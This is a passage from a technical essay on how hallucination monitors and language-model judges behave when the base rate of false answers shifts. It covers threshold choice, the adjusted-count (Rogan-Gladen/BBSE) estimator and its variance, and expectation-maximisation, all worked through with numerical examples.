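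Suppose 10% of a model's answers are false, and developers train a monitor on equal numbers of false and correct answers. Giving each false answer nine times the weight of a correct one has the same effect. In both cases, the odds implied by the monitor's scores are nine times too high, so a score of 0.5 means a 10% chance that the answer is false. Haupt derives the correction from Bayes' rule in a blog post on resampling, and the same correction applies to a new base rate.

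Correcting scores from the wrong starting base rate can cause large errors. If the base rate then drops from 10% to 5%, a score of 0.5 from this monitor should become 5%, because the monitor's implicit prior is 50%. A team that starts from the 10% it observed will calculate 32%.

The probe of Obeso and colleagues is a more complicated case. Most tokens lie outside any entity, and the training data label all of these as not hallucinated. To stop them from dominating training, Obeso and colleagues gave every token inside an entity, false or correct, ten times the weight. If 20% of tokens lie inside entities and a tenth of those are false, then 2% of all tokens are false, but they carry 7% of the total weight.

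This weighting is milder than a tenfold weight on false tokens alone. Among tokens inside entities, the weights cancel out, so the share of false ones stays at 10%. The weighting mainly inflates scores where the hidden state doesn't make clear whether a token belongs to an entity. It also fades as the training objective shifts from single tokens to whole entities.

The scores may also not match the real base rate because Obeso and colleagues chose prompts that would produce many hallucinations, and their automatic labels contain errors. A score of 0.5 from this probe may therefore not mean a 50% chance of hallucination, even before anything shifts. The detection measures they report, AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate, would not reveal such an offset.

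A labelled sample from the source setting would reveal it, because the average of calibrated scores equals the share of false answers. Monitor B's scores average 0.46 when only 20% of the answers are false. B's implicit prior is 60%, which is different from its average score.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

With a correct probability for each answer, the best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed error costs M and correct decisions cost nothing. If an answer is false with probability p, raising an alarm costs (1 − p)F on average and staying silent costs pM. The alarm is cheaper when

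p > F / (F + M)

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed error is nine times as bad, it is 0.1. Elkan gives a more general version, with a separate loss for each of the four outcomes.

The base rate does not appear in this rule because p already reflects it. A threshold on the old, uncorrected score, however, has to change with the base rate. Suppose a monitor was calibrated at a base rate of 50%, with equal costs and a threshold of 0.5. When the base rate falls to 10%, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/9. An answer is now as likely to be false as true when the old score gives odds of 9, so the threshold on that score becomes 0.9. If the team keeps the threshold at 0.5, answers that score just above it will be correct nine times out of ten.

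Sometimes the best rule is to raise no alarms. If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is 5%, even monitor A's top group isn't worth flagging, because the chance of an error there is only 24%. Flagging it would catch 30 errors but raise 95 false alarms. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 9% and flagging the group is worthwhile. For GPT-5.1 in *HALLMARK*, at a base rate of 2%, the alarms are worthwhile only if missing a hallucinated entry is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

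Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known dataset on German loan applicants comes with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank makes no loan in either case, so its cash flow is the same and the two costs should be equal.

It is easy to make a similar mistake with a monitor by counting a check as free when it finds an error. If a person checks every flagged answer, each check costs the same whether or not the answer is false. Assuming the check always catches the error, an alarm is worthwhile when p is above the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error. If a check costs 10 and a missed error costs 20, the threshold is 0.5. The mistake would lower it to 0.33.

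Some developers account for how serious each kind of error is by changing the mix of training data. For a classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5, Elkan proved that getting the effect of a 0.1 threshold requires reducing the number of correct answers in the training data to a ninth of the original. But Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and calculating the threshold afterwards, partly because rebalancing has little effect on some standard learning methods. Leaving the data unchanged also avoids training the classifier on an artificial base rate.

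### Goals that need a new threshold

A team with a false-positive budget can keep its threshold under prior shift. If it allows alarms on 10% of correct answers, the threshold depends only on the scores of correct answers, and their distribution is unchanged. A threshold set for a target true-positive rate can also stay the same. A limit on the total number of alarms may require a new threshold, because the share of answers that trigger alarms depends on the base rate. In the running example, that share is 29% at a base rate of 30% and 11% at 2%.

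A precision target usually needs a new threshold when the base rate changes. For half of all alarms to be right, TPR / FPR must equal (1 − π) / π, which is 2.3 at a base rate of 30%, 19 at 5% and 49 at 2%. Raising the threshold generally increases this ratio but catches fewer errors. The target may also be unattainable at any threshold. Monitor A's highest ratio is 6, when it flags only its top group, so at a base rate of 5% its precision cannot exceed 24%.

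Many benchmarks choose thresholds by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It can be written as a fraction:

F1 = 2 × errors caught / (alarms + all errors)

Adding an alarm on an answer with probability p of being false increases the numerator of F1 by 2p on average and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold is half the highest F1 the monitor can reach, a result that *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives with calculus. Since F1 is at most 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) points out.

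The threshold that maximizes F1 can move with the base rate, even on corrected probabilities, because the highest possible F1 changes. For monitor A, flagging only the top group gives the best F1 (0.60) at a base rate of 20%. At 60%, flagging the top two groups is best (0.83), and at 90%, flagging every answer is best (0.95).

| Goal | Threshold on the old score | Threshold on the corrected probability |
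|---|---|---|
| Fixed false-positive rate | Stays | Changes in value, but flags the same answers |
| Lowest expected cost | Moves | Stays |
| Fixed precision | Moves | Usually moves |
| Best F1 | Usually moves | Usually moves |

### Moving thresholds between domains with 93% and 2.5% errors

*HalluScan* tested what happens when thresholds don't move with the base rate. Four small language models each answered 50 questions in each of three domains, giving 200 answers per domain. The share of false answers was 93% for TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), 74% for real search queries and 2.5% for school science questions. For each of six detection methods, none of them activation probes, *HalluScan* took the threshold with the best F1 in one domain and applied it in all three.

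A monitor that flags every answer is a useful baseline. It catches every error and its precision equals the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). The table shows this F1 next to the average F1 of the six methods.

| Domain where the thresholds were chosen | F1 at 2.5% errors | F1 at 74% errors | F1 at 93% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% errors | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 74% errors | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
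| 93% errors | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Alarm on every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

*HalluScan* attributes the pattern to the different error rates and concludes that each domain needs its own threshold. It also treats 0.82 and 0.85 as successful transfer between the two high-error domains. These values look much worse beside the last row, because raising an alarm on every answer does better in both domains and requires no detector.

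Flagging every answer even gets a higher F1 than using thresholds chosen in the same domain. This should not happen if each threshold was chosen by a full search for the best F1 and tested on the same answers, because that search includes the option of flagging everything. The search may have left out very low thresholds, or the thresholds may have been chosen and tested on different answers.

Several of the methods barely separate false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.69 over all domains. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* proves that when a score carries no information, flagging everything gives the best F1, which is close to 1 at high base rates and close to 0 at low ones. The jump from 0.06 to 0.85 could therefore occur even if the detectors' scores carried no information.

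The thresholds from the domain with few errors failed in the opposite way. Nearly every alarm is right when 93% of the answers are false, so an F1 of 0.39 means these thresholds caught only about a quarter of the errors. They were set using just five false answers, all from one model, so a different sample might have produced quite different thresholds.

The experiment supports choosing a threshold for each domain, but it can't show how much of the failure comes from the change in base rate. The questions also changed, and the scores of false and correct answers may have changed too. Correcting for the base rate would fix only the part of the failure caused by that change.

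## Estimating the new error rate from the share of alarms

The corrections to precision, scores and thresholds all require the new base rate. A team without labels for the new answers can estimate it from the share of answers that trigger alarms. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate the share of people who are ill from the share of positive tests. The formula uses the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates from the source setting, so the estimate is right only if both rates still hold in the target setting.

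### Why the alarm share is not the error rate

Suppose a monitor catches 72% of false answers and flags 10% of correct ones, the same rates that the adapter version of Obeso and colleagues' probe reached on entities. The alarm share a, meaning the share of all answers that raise an alarm, is then

a = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

| True base rate | Alarm share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 22.4% |
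| 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 60% | 47.2% |
| 100% | 72.0% |

The alarm share overestimates the base rate when errors are rare and underestimates it when they are common. The two are equal only when the base rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), here 26.3%, because there are then as many false alarms as missed errors. The alarm share also understates changes in the base rate, falling only 9 points when the base rate falls 15, from 20% to 5%.

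A fairly accurate classifier has the same problem. In 2005 Forman trained one on 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and it reached an F1 of nearly 90% in cross-validation. Counting the examples it labeled positive still gave poor estimates of the share of positives once the mix of classes in the test data changed.

### The adjusted count

Solving the equation for π gives the adjusted count:

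π = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For an alarm share of 22.4%, the estimated error rate is (0.224 − 0.10) / (0.72 − 0.10) = 0.20, or 20%. If 1,000 answers were all correct, the monitor would raise about 100 alarms. Replacing a correct answer with a false one adds 0.62 alarms on average. The monitor raised 224 alarms, 124 more than expected, so about 124 / 0.62 = 200 answers are false, although the team doesn't know which ones.

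Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), they showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. Others had already derived it, including the epidemiologists Buck and Gart in 1966.

Forman brought the problem into machine learning with a 2005 paper that, according to *Multi-Label Quantification* (Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani, 2022), was the first to treat estimating class shares as a task of its own, now known as quantification. Forman (2008), in *Quantifying counts and costs via classification*, gives tracking the number of influenza cases from month to month as one use. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, derived the correction again for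 any number of classes, and learned of the earlier work only after submitting their paper. They called the method black-box shift estimation, or BBSE, because it needs only a classifier's outputs.

### What has to stay the same

The adjusted count requires the true-positive and false-positive rates at the chosen threshold to be the same in the target setting as in the source setting, which prior shift guarantees.

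But the two rates can stay the same even when the scores within each class change. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a new model version raises the scores of many false answers from 0.80 to 0.95. Those answers raised an alarm before and still do, so the adjusted count doesn't change. The formula for correcting single scores would fail, because it requires the whole distribution of scores in each class to stay the same. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) calls the less demanding condition, that only the two rates stay the same, the weak prior probability shift assumption.

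This estimate can still be wrong when the mix of errors changes. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of invented names and 54% of wrong dates. If errors are split evenly between the two, the true-positive rate is 72%. If three quarters are wrong dates, it drops to 63%, even though the monitor catches each kind as well as before. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suggest a remedy for factors that a team can observe, such as the length of an answer. The team measures the true-positive and false-positive rates separately for short and long answers, corrects the estimate for each group, and combines the results.

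The share of alarms alone rarely shows whether a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates have changed, because nearly any share fits some base rate. Sorting answers into more than two groups allows a check. Monitor A from the earlier example put 60%, 30% and 10% of false answers into its top, middle and bottom groups, and 10%, 30% and 60% of correct ones. The middle group therefore holds 30% of all answers at every base rate. If its share rises to 40%, a new base rate can't be the only cause. A share that stays at 30% is weaker evidence that the monitor's rates are unchanged, because the proportions of false and correct answers it puts in the top and bottom groups may still have changed.

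Lipton and colleagues describe a more general check of the same kind. It reweights the labelled source data to match the estimated class shares, then tests whether the reweighted data resemble the target data. They also propose a simpler test for whether anything has changed, which compares the classifier's outputs in the two settings. For a monitor, this means comparing the two alarm shares, which requires no labels. A difference larger than expected by chance shows that something has changed, but it could be the base rate, the monitor's error rates or both.

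### More than two classes

Some monitors distinguish more than two classes. The labels in Obeso and colleagues' training data, for instance, separate claims that sources don't support from those with insufficient information. BBSE handles such cases with a confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier assigns each output to each true class. For the two-class monitor, the matrix C is

| | False answers | Correct answers |
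|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| No alarm | 0.28 | 0.90 |

If q lists the true class shares and μ the shares of the classifier's outputs, then

μ = C·q, so q = C⁻¹·μ

Here, q = (0.20, 0.80) gives μ = (0.224, 0.776). The matrix has an inverse because its determinant, TPR − FPR, is 0.62 and not zero. A monitor that flags false and correct answers equally often has a determinant of zero, so its alarms carry no information about the base rate. With more classes, the inverse exists if no column of the matrix is a weighted sum of the others.

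Lipton and colleagues also require prior shift and a source sample that includes every class found in the target data. The classifier can be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated. They solve for w, the ratio of each class's new share to its old one, using a matrix whose entries are shares of all source answers. If the base rate rises from 10% to 20%, w is 2 for false answers and 0.89 for correct ones. The same ratios correct individual scores for a new base rate.

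They also prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated ratios. With m labelled source answers, n unlabelled target answers and k classes, it is

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K / σ²) · (‖w‖²·log m / m + k·log n / n)

K is a constant, and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of shares. σ is close to zero if the classifier can barely separate some classes or if a class is rare in the source data. The error shrinks with more data of both kinds and grows with the size of the shift.

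The bound holds with high probability, but only if m is larger than 80·log m / σ². For a monitor with the rates above and a source base rate of 10%, σ is about 0.07, so the guarantee applies only above roughly 210,000 labelled answers. If half of the source answers are false, the threshold is about 7,900. Few teams have that many labels, so the bound is more useful for showing what affects the error than for predicting its size. It also supports Lipton and colleagues' advice to collect equal numbers of labelled examples from each class when the future class shares are unknown.

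Correcting many classes at once adds a lot of noise. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six grades, from strong reject to strong accept, and overuses the middle ones. They estimated its confusion matrix from 200 labelled papers. The true number of weak accepts was 250, the judge's average count was 312, and the corrected average was 265. The true number of weak rejects was 300, the judge's average count was 322, and the corrected average was 280, so the error barely shrank. The correction also more than tripled the standard errors of both averages.

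### How much the estimate varies

Even with known rates, the alarm share in a sample varies by chance. Its standard error is the square root of a(1 − a) / n. The adjusted count divides the alarm share by TPR − FPR, so its standard error is

√(a(1 − a) / n) / (TPR − FPR)

If the monitor flags 22.4% of 1,000 unlabelled answers, that share has a standard error of 1.3 points. Dividing by 0.62 gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the base rate, so its 95% interval runs from about 16% to 24%. In Roig's tests, the gap between a model's best and worst temperature was typically about 2 points, so 1,000 answers are too few to detect it reliably. Reducing the base rate's standard error to half a point requires about 18,000 answers.

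Weaker monitors need far more data. If the true-positive rate were 30% instead of 72%, the standard error for 1,000 answers would be 5.5 points. The formula also assumes the answers are independent. A thousand entities from 50 long answers contain less information than a thousand from separate answers, because errors in the same answer tend to occur together.

The true-positive and false-positive rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labelled answers. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this error. In the notation used here, with m₁ labelled false answers and m₀ labelled correct ones, the variance of the estimated base rate is

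[a(1 − a)/n + π²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − π)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

The table shows the resulting standard errors in percentage points for a base rate of 20%, if half of the labelled answers are false.

| Labelled source answers | 1,000 unlabelled answers | Unlimited unlabelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Both rates known exactly | 2.1 | 0 |

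With 200 labels, most of the error in the estimate comes from the labelled set, so collecting more unlabelled answers barely helps. If the measured false-positive rate is one point too low, the estimated base rate is about 1.3 points too high. The same mistake in the true-positive rate shifts the estimate by only 0.3 points, because there are fewer false answers than correct ones.

Labels for correct answers therefore reduce the standard error more in this example. Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small pilot sample first, such as ten answers of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. With 200 labels, their rule assigns about 65 to false answers and 135 to correct ones, which lowers the standard error from 4.6 to 4.3 points.

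A change in the base rate is easier to estimate than its level. When a team compares two settings with the same monitor, the difference between the two adjusted counts is

π₂ − π₁ = (a₂ − a₁) / (TPR − FPR)

The false-positive rate drops out of the numerator, so an error in it matters much less, but the noise in the two alarm shares remains. With 1,000 answers per setting, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so a two-point temperature effect would still be hard to detect.

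### Choosing a threshold for counting

The threshold that gives the best alarms isn't necessarily the best one for estimating the base rate, so a team can use one threshold for alarms and another for counting. *QuaPy* (Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2021), a software library for quantification, includes several rules that Forman proposed for counting. One picks the threshold with the largest difference between TPR and FPR. Another, the median sweep, calculates the adjusted count at every threshold and takes the median. A variant of the sweep leaves out thresholds where TPR minus FPR is 0.25 or less, because dividing by a small difference makes the estimate unstable.

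The largest difference between TPR and FPR is a good guide to choosing a threshold, but it ignores the noise in the alarm share. Monitor A has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% if it flags only its top group, and 90% and 40% if it flags the top two. The difference is 50 points in both cases. At a base rate of 20%, however, the error rate estimated from 1,000 answers has a standard error of 2.5 points with the higher threshold and 3.2 points with the lower one.

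A team can also average the scores instead of counting alarms. Taking the average directly as the base rate doesn't work, even for calibrated scores. Monitor A's scores average 0.20 at a base rate of 20%, but when the base rate falls to 5%, the average falls only to 0.16. Like the alarm share, it needs an adjustment:

π = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s is the average score of all the new answers, and s₁ and s₀ are the average scores of false and correct answers in the source setting. For the badly calibrated monitor B, s₁ is 0.74 and s₀ is 0.39. At a base rate of 5%, its scores average 0.4075, so the estimate is (0.4075 − 0.39) / (0.74 − 0.39), which is exactly 5%.

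This probabilistic version uses more of the information in the scores, but the gain can be small. For monitor A, it reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 2.4 points. It is more useful when a classifier never predicts a rare class, because counting then gives a confusion matrix with no inverse, while the average scores may still differ between classes. It requires the average score of each class to stay fixed, so the new model version that raised scores from 0.80 to 0.95 would bias this estimate but leave the adjusted count correct.

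### Tests on language-model judges

Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted count on another kind of error detector, a language model that judges whether other models' answers are correct. In simulations, the judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Each simulation used 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled answers. Across 21 levels of true accuracy, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw count almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

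They then used real data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' responses and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and 10% of the human votes served as labels. The correction reduced the average bias in the estimated win rate for all six models tested. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide could reveal a move to a much harder subject, but not a change of a few points.

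These results don't show whether the correction still works after a real change of setting. In the Chatbot Arena test, Lee and colleagues split the data at random, so the labelled and unlabelled pairs came from the same distribution. They also simulated a shift, and the adjusted count stayed unbiased while competing estimators did not, but they kept the judge's two error rates fixed. The image experiments have the same limitation, because Lipton and colleagues created the shift by resampling the classes.

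If the labels come from the target setting, a team may estimate the error rate more precisely without the monitor. In the running example, labelling 200 random target answers and counting the errors gives a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with at least 4.1 for the adjusted count with 200 labels split evenly between the classes. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be at least 85% accurate to be worth using, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough to be worth using, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

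The adjusted count is more attractive when the labels already exist, because a team can reuse them for each new setting as long as the two rates stay the same. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference, another way to combine labels with a judge's verdicts, is more precise than the adjusted count. But their proof requires the labelled and unlabelled answers to come from the same distribution, and old labelled answers no longer do once the base rate has changed.

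### Negative estimates and silent monitors

When the alarm share is lower than the false-positive rate, the adjusted count is negative. This can happen by chance if errors are rare. At a true base rate of 2%, the monitor in the running example flags 11.2% of answers on average. In a sample of 200 answers, it flags fewer than 10% about a quarter of the time, which makes the estimate negative.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) used a language model to check whether products, films and businesses recommended by other language models existed in a given catalogue, and measured the checker's errors with 201 human labels. Correcting for these errors changed the range of hallucination rates for Amazon toys from 49–61% to 44–65%. For films, the correction produced negative rates for three of the four models. Ravikumar attributes this to the small number of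 labels, since only three of the labelled films were missing from the catalogue.

The published figures suggest that the negative estimates came specifically from having too few labels for genuine films. They imply that the human labels covered 43 films, and that the checker's only mistake was to mark one of the 40 genuine films as missing, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The four models had raw hallucination rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, so the correction made the three below 2.5% negative. With one mistake in 40, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 13%. Narrowing that range would have required many more labels for genuine films, and more labels for missing films would not have helped.

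A strongly negative estimate can also be a warning. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, notes that estimates below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Even if every answer were correct, the monitor in the running example would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of raising no alarms on 100 answers. If this happened, the team should suspect that the false-positive rate has changed or that the monitor has stopped working.

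*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a company that used a language model to judge conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. The adjusted count can't recover the error rate in this case, because with no alarms its numerator is zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

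However, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. The gate did not use those notes and reacted only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed checks. For the defects that reviewers cared about, the gate's true-positive and false-positive rates were therefore both close to zero, and no correction could help. The notes might have served as alarms if someone had measured how often they were right.

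Zhang and colleagues also calculate what the true defect rate would be if a gate with low sensitivity did raise alarms. With an alarm share of 10%, a true-positive rate of 18% to 22% and a false-positive rate of 0% to 5%, it would be between 29% and 56%. They call this only an order-of-magnitude illustration, because they never measured the false-positive rate and their true-positive rate counts recurring types of defect instead of individual defects.

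### Shrinking the estimate or giving it a distribution

The simplest way to deal with a negative estimate is to replace it with zero, as Lipton and colleagues do with negative class ratios. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, instead make the whole estimate more cautious. They write each ratio as w = 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means no change, and choose the θ that minimises

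‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ·‖θ‖

C is again the matrix of source shares, and b is the change in the shares of the classifier's outputs between the two settings. The first term measures how poorly θ fits that change. The second penalises large shifts, and its weight Δ reflects the uncertainty in the confusion matrix. The method then multiplies θ by a factor λ between 0 and 1. If the source base rate is 10% and the estimate is 20%, a λ of 0.5 reduces the estimate to 15%.

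Their error bound, unlike that of Lipton and colleagues, doesn't require a minimum number of labels. They suggest a rough rule for setting λ, which applies either the full correction or none. In the running example, with a source base rate of 10%, 1,000 labelled answers and changes up to 20%, the rule would apply the full correction once there are about 730 unlabelled answers. In tests on images, the method improved accuracy most when samples were small and shifts were large.

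Azizzadenesheli and colleagues wanted to retrain a classifier, and for that purpose a cautious estimate, shrunk towards the old value, can be better than a noisy one. A team tracking the base rate has more reason to hesitate before shrinking the estimate, because shrinking makes real changes look smaller.

Ziegler and Czyż avoid negative estimates with a Bayesian model. The model starts with a prior distribution over the base rate and the monitor's error rates, then updates it with the labelled and unlabelled counts to produce a range of plausible base rates between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a monitor with known error rates flags 16 of 200 answers, and the adjusted count is −3%. With a prior that treats all base rates as equally likely, the model gives a 95% probability that the base rate is below about 6%.

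In simulations with five classes, 1,000 labelled examples and 500 unlabelled ones, the model's best single estimate was about as accurate as BBSE's. The model's main advantage is that it shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the monitor can't tell false answers from correct ones, the distribution of the base rate stays as wide as the prior.

*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) extends this approach by letting similar classes share information. This helps with rare classes but is of little use for a monitor with only two classes. All these methods reduce a monitor's output to a few categories or an average. Expectation-maximisation, the other common approach, uses every score and keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but it needs calibrated scores.

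## Estimating the new error rate by expectation-maximisation

If a team knew the new base rate, it could correct every score with the odds formula, and the corrected scores would average to that rate. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses this relationship to estimate the rate. It starts from the old base rate, corrects the scores, takes their average as the new estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

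In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed this procedure for classifiers in general. Their original problem was to identify the land cover in each pixel of a remote-sensing image, as Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*.

### Two steps, repeated

Let sᵢ be the monitor's score for answer i, πₛ the source base rate and π the current estimate, which starts at πₛ. The first step corrects every score:

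pᵢ = sᵢ·(π/πₛ) / [sᵢ·(π/πₛ) + (1 − sᵢ)·(1 − π)/(1 − πₛ)]

This is the odds correction for a new base rate, written for probabilities. The second step averages the results over all n answers:

new π = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Each round goes back to the original scores sᵢ, so the corrections don't pile up. Neither step needs a label for any new answer.

Suppose a monitor sorts answers into three groups by score, and the high group contains 70% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. In the source setting half of the answers were false, so 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5% of the answers in the high group were false, and a calibrated monitor gives that group a score of 0.875.

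| Group | Share of all false answers | Share of all correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 10% | 0.875 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 0.125 |

Now the base rate falls to 20%. Of 1,000 new answers, 220 are in the high group, 200 in the middle and 580 in the low. The team can see these counts but doesn't know which answers are false.

In the first round π equals πₛ, so the scores don't change, and their average is 0.22 × 0.875 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.125 = 0.365. In the second round, the base-rate odds have fallen from 1 to 0.365 / 0.635 = 0.575, so the algorithm multiplies the odds of every score by 0.575. The high group's odds fall from 7 to 4.02, which is a probability of 0.801. The average score falls to 0.293.

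| Round | High | Middle | Low | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 80.1% | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 29.3% | 5.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 25.5% | 4.7% | 23.3% |
| 10 | 64.1% | 20.3% | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Limit | 63.6% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 20.0% |

The first round gives the average of the old scores, which covers less than half of the distance to the true rate. Each later round closes a little over a third of the remaining gap. At the end, the probabilities of the groups are also right. The high group has 220 answers, including 140 of the 200 false ones, so its probability is 140 / 220, or 63.6%.

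### The likelihood behind the algorithm

EM finds the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. For scores sorted into groups, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, write the logarithm of that probability as

L(π) = Σₖ nₖ · log(π·f₁(k) + (1 − π)·f₀(k))

Here nₖ is the number of new answers in group k, and f₁(k) and f₀(k) are the shares of false and of correct answers that fall into it. In the example this becomes

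L(π) = 580·log(0.7 − 0.6π) + 220·log(0.1 + 0.6π) + constant

The middle group is equally common among false and correct answers, so it adds only a constant and gives no information about the base rate. The curve peaks at a base rate of 20%. With natural logarithms, it is 10 lower at 30%, 13 lower at 10% and 84 lower at 50%.

If the scores are calibrated, each score and the source base rate together determine the ratio f₁/f₀ at that score. These ratios are enough to locate the peak, so the algorithm doesn't use f₁ and f₀ themselves.

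Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that this curve is concave for any number of classes. Each term is the logarithm of a straight-line function of π, so each term, and therefore their sum, can only bend downwards. The curve has no lower second peak where EM could get stuck, so EM reaches the top from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1.

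A concave curve can still have a flat top, and then many base rates fit equally well. With two classes, this happens only if every score in the sample is as common among false answers as among correct ones. For example, a monitor trained at a base rate of 50% might give every answer a score of 0.5. The adjusted count then fails visibly, with a division by zero. But EM returns 50%, the value it started from, which a team could easily mistake for evidence that the base rate hasn't changed.

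Weak monitors cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of false answers and 40% of correct ones, and the base rate falls from 50% to 20% as before. EM still converges to 20%, but its estimate is 40% after ten rounds and about 21% after a hundred. A team that stops EM too early will report a base rate too close to the old one.

EM also hides the warning that a strongly negative adjusted count would give, because in the same situation it settles at a base rate of zero.

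### What miscalibrated scores do to the estimate

EM treats the scores as probabilities, so errors in the scores carry over to the estimated base rate. Suppose the monitor in the example sorts answers into the same three groups but gives them more extreme scores, or less extreme ones.

| Scores of the high, middle and low groups | Estimate when 50% are false | Estimate when 20% are false |
|---|---|---|
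| 0.875, 0.5, 0.125 (calibrated) | 50% | 20% |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 (overconfident) | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 (underconfident) | 50% | 5% |

An overconfident monitor makes the change in error rate look too small, and an underconfident one makes it look too large. With either monitor, EM recovers exactly the right base rate on data from the source setting, so running it there would not reveal the miscalibration. Garg, Wu and colleagues derive the same pattern in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) for a simple two-class case, where the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift.

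Scores that are consistently too high or too low can cause much larger errors. Monitor B from the earlier example, which gives scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, has a source base rate of 20%, an average score of 0.46 and an implicit prior of 60%. The result of EM depends on which of these numbers the team enters as πₛ.

| Source rate entered | Estimate when 20% are false | Estimate when 5% are false |
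|---|---|---|
| 20%, the share of false answers among the labels | 100% | 100% |
| 46%, the average score | 46% | 28% |
| 60%, the implicit prior | 20% | 5% |

The first row is the most natural choice, but it performs worst. Even in the source setting, where nothing has changed, the estimate climbs from 20% to 46%, then to 67%, and eventually to 100%. This happens because B's lowest score is 0.20, so with a source rate of 20%, no group counts as evidence that an answer is correct.

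With the average score as the source rate, EM at least estimates no change when there is none. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this holds in general, given enough data, and that no other choice of source rate guarantees it when scores are miscalibrated. But the values in the second row aren't base rates, and they understate the change. The fall from 46% to 28% reduces the odds by about half, while the true fall from 20% to 5% reduces them by almost four fifths.

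The third row is exact because B's scores are wrong only by a constant in the log odds. A team could work out the 60% from labelled source answers, but it could equally use those labels to correct the scores.

### Calibrating the scores first

The most popular correction is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a number T before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose T so that the probabilities fit a labelled sample. Sampling temperature applies the same formula to the language model's logits and changes which words it picks, whereas temperature scaling changes only the monitor's scores. A team could run its language model at a sampling temperature of 1 and its monitor with a T of 2.5.

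For a monitor with two classes, temperature scaling replaces σ(z) with σ(z/T), where z is the monitor's logit. This can correct the overconfident and underconfident monitors above, whose scores are too far from 0.5 or too close to it. Monitor B can't be corrected this way because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 whatever T is, so B's middle group, where 20% of the answers are false, would still score above 0.5.

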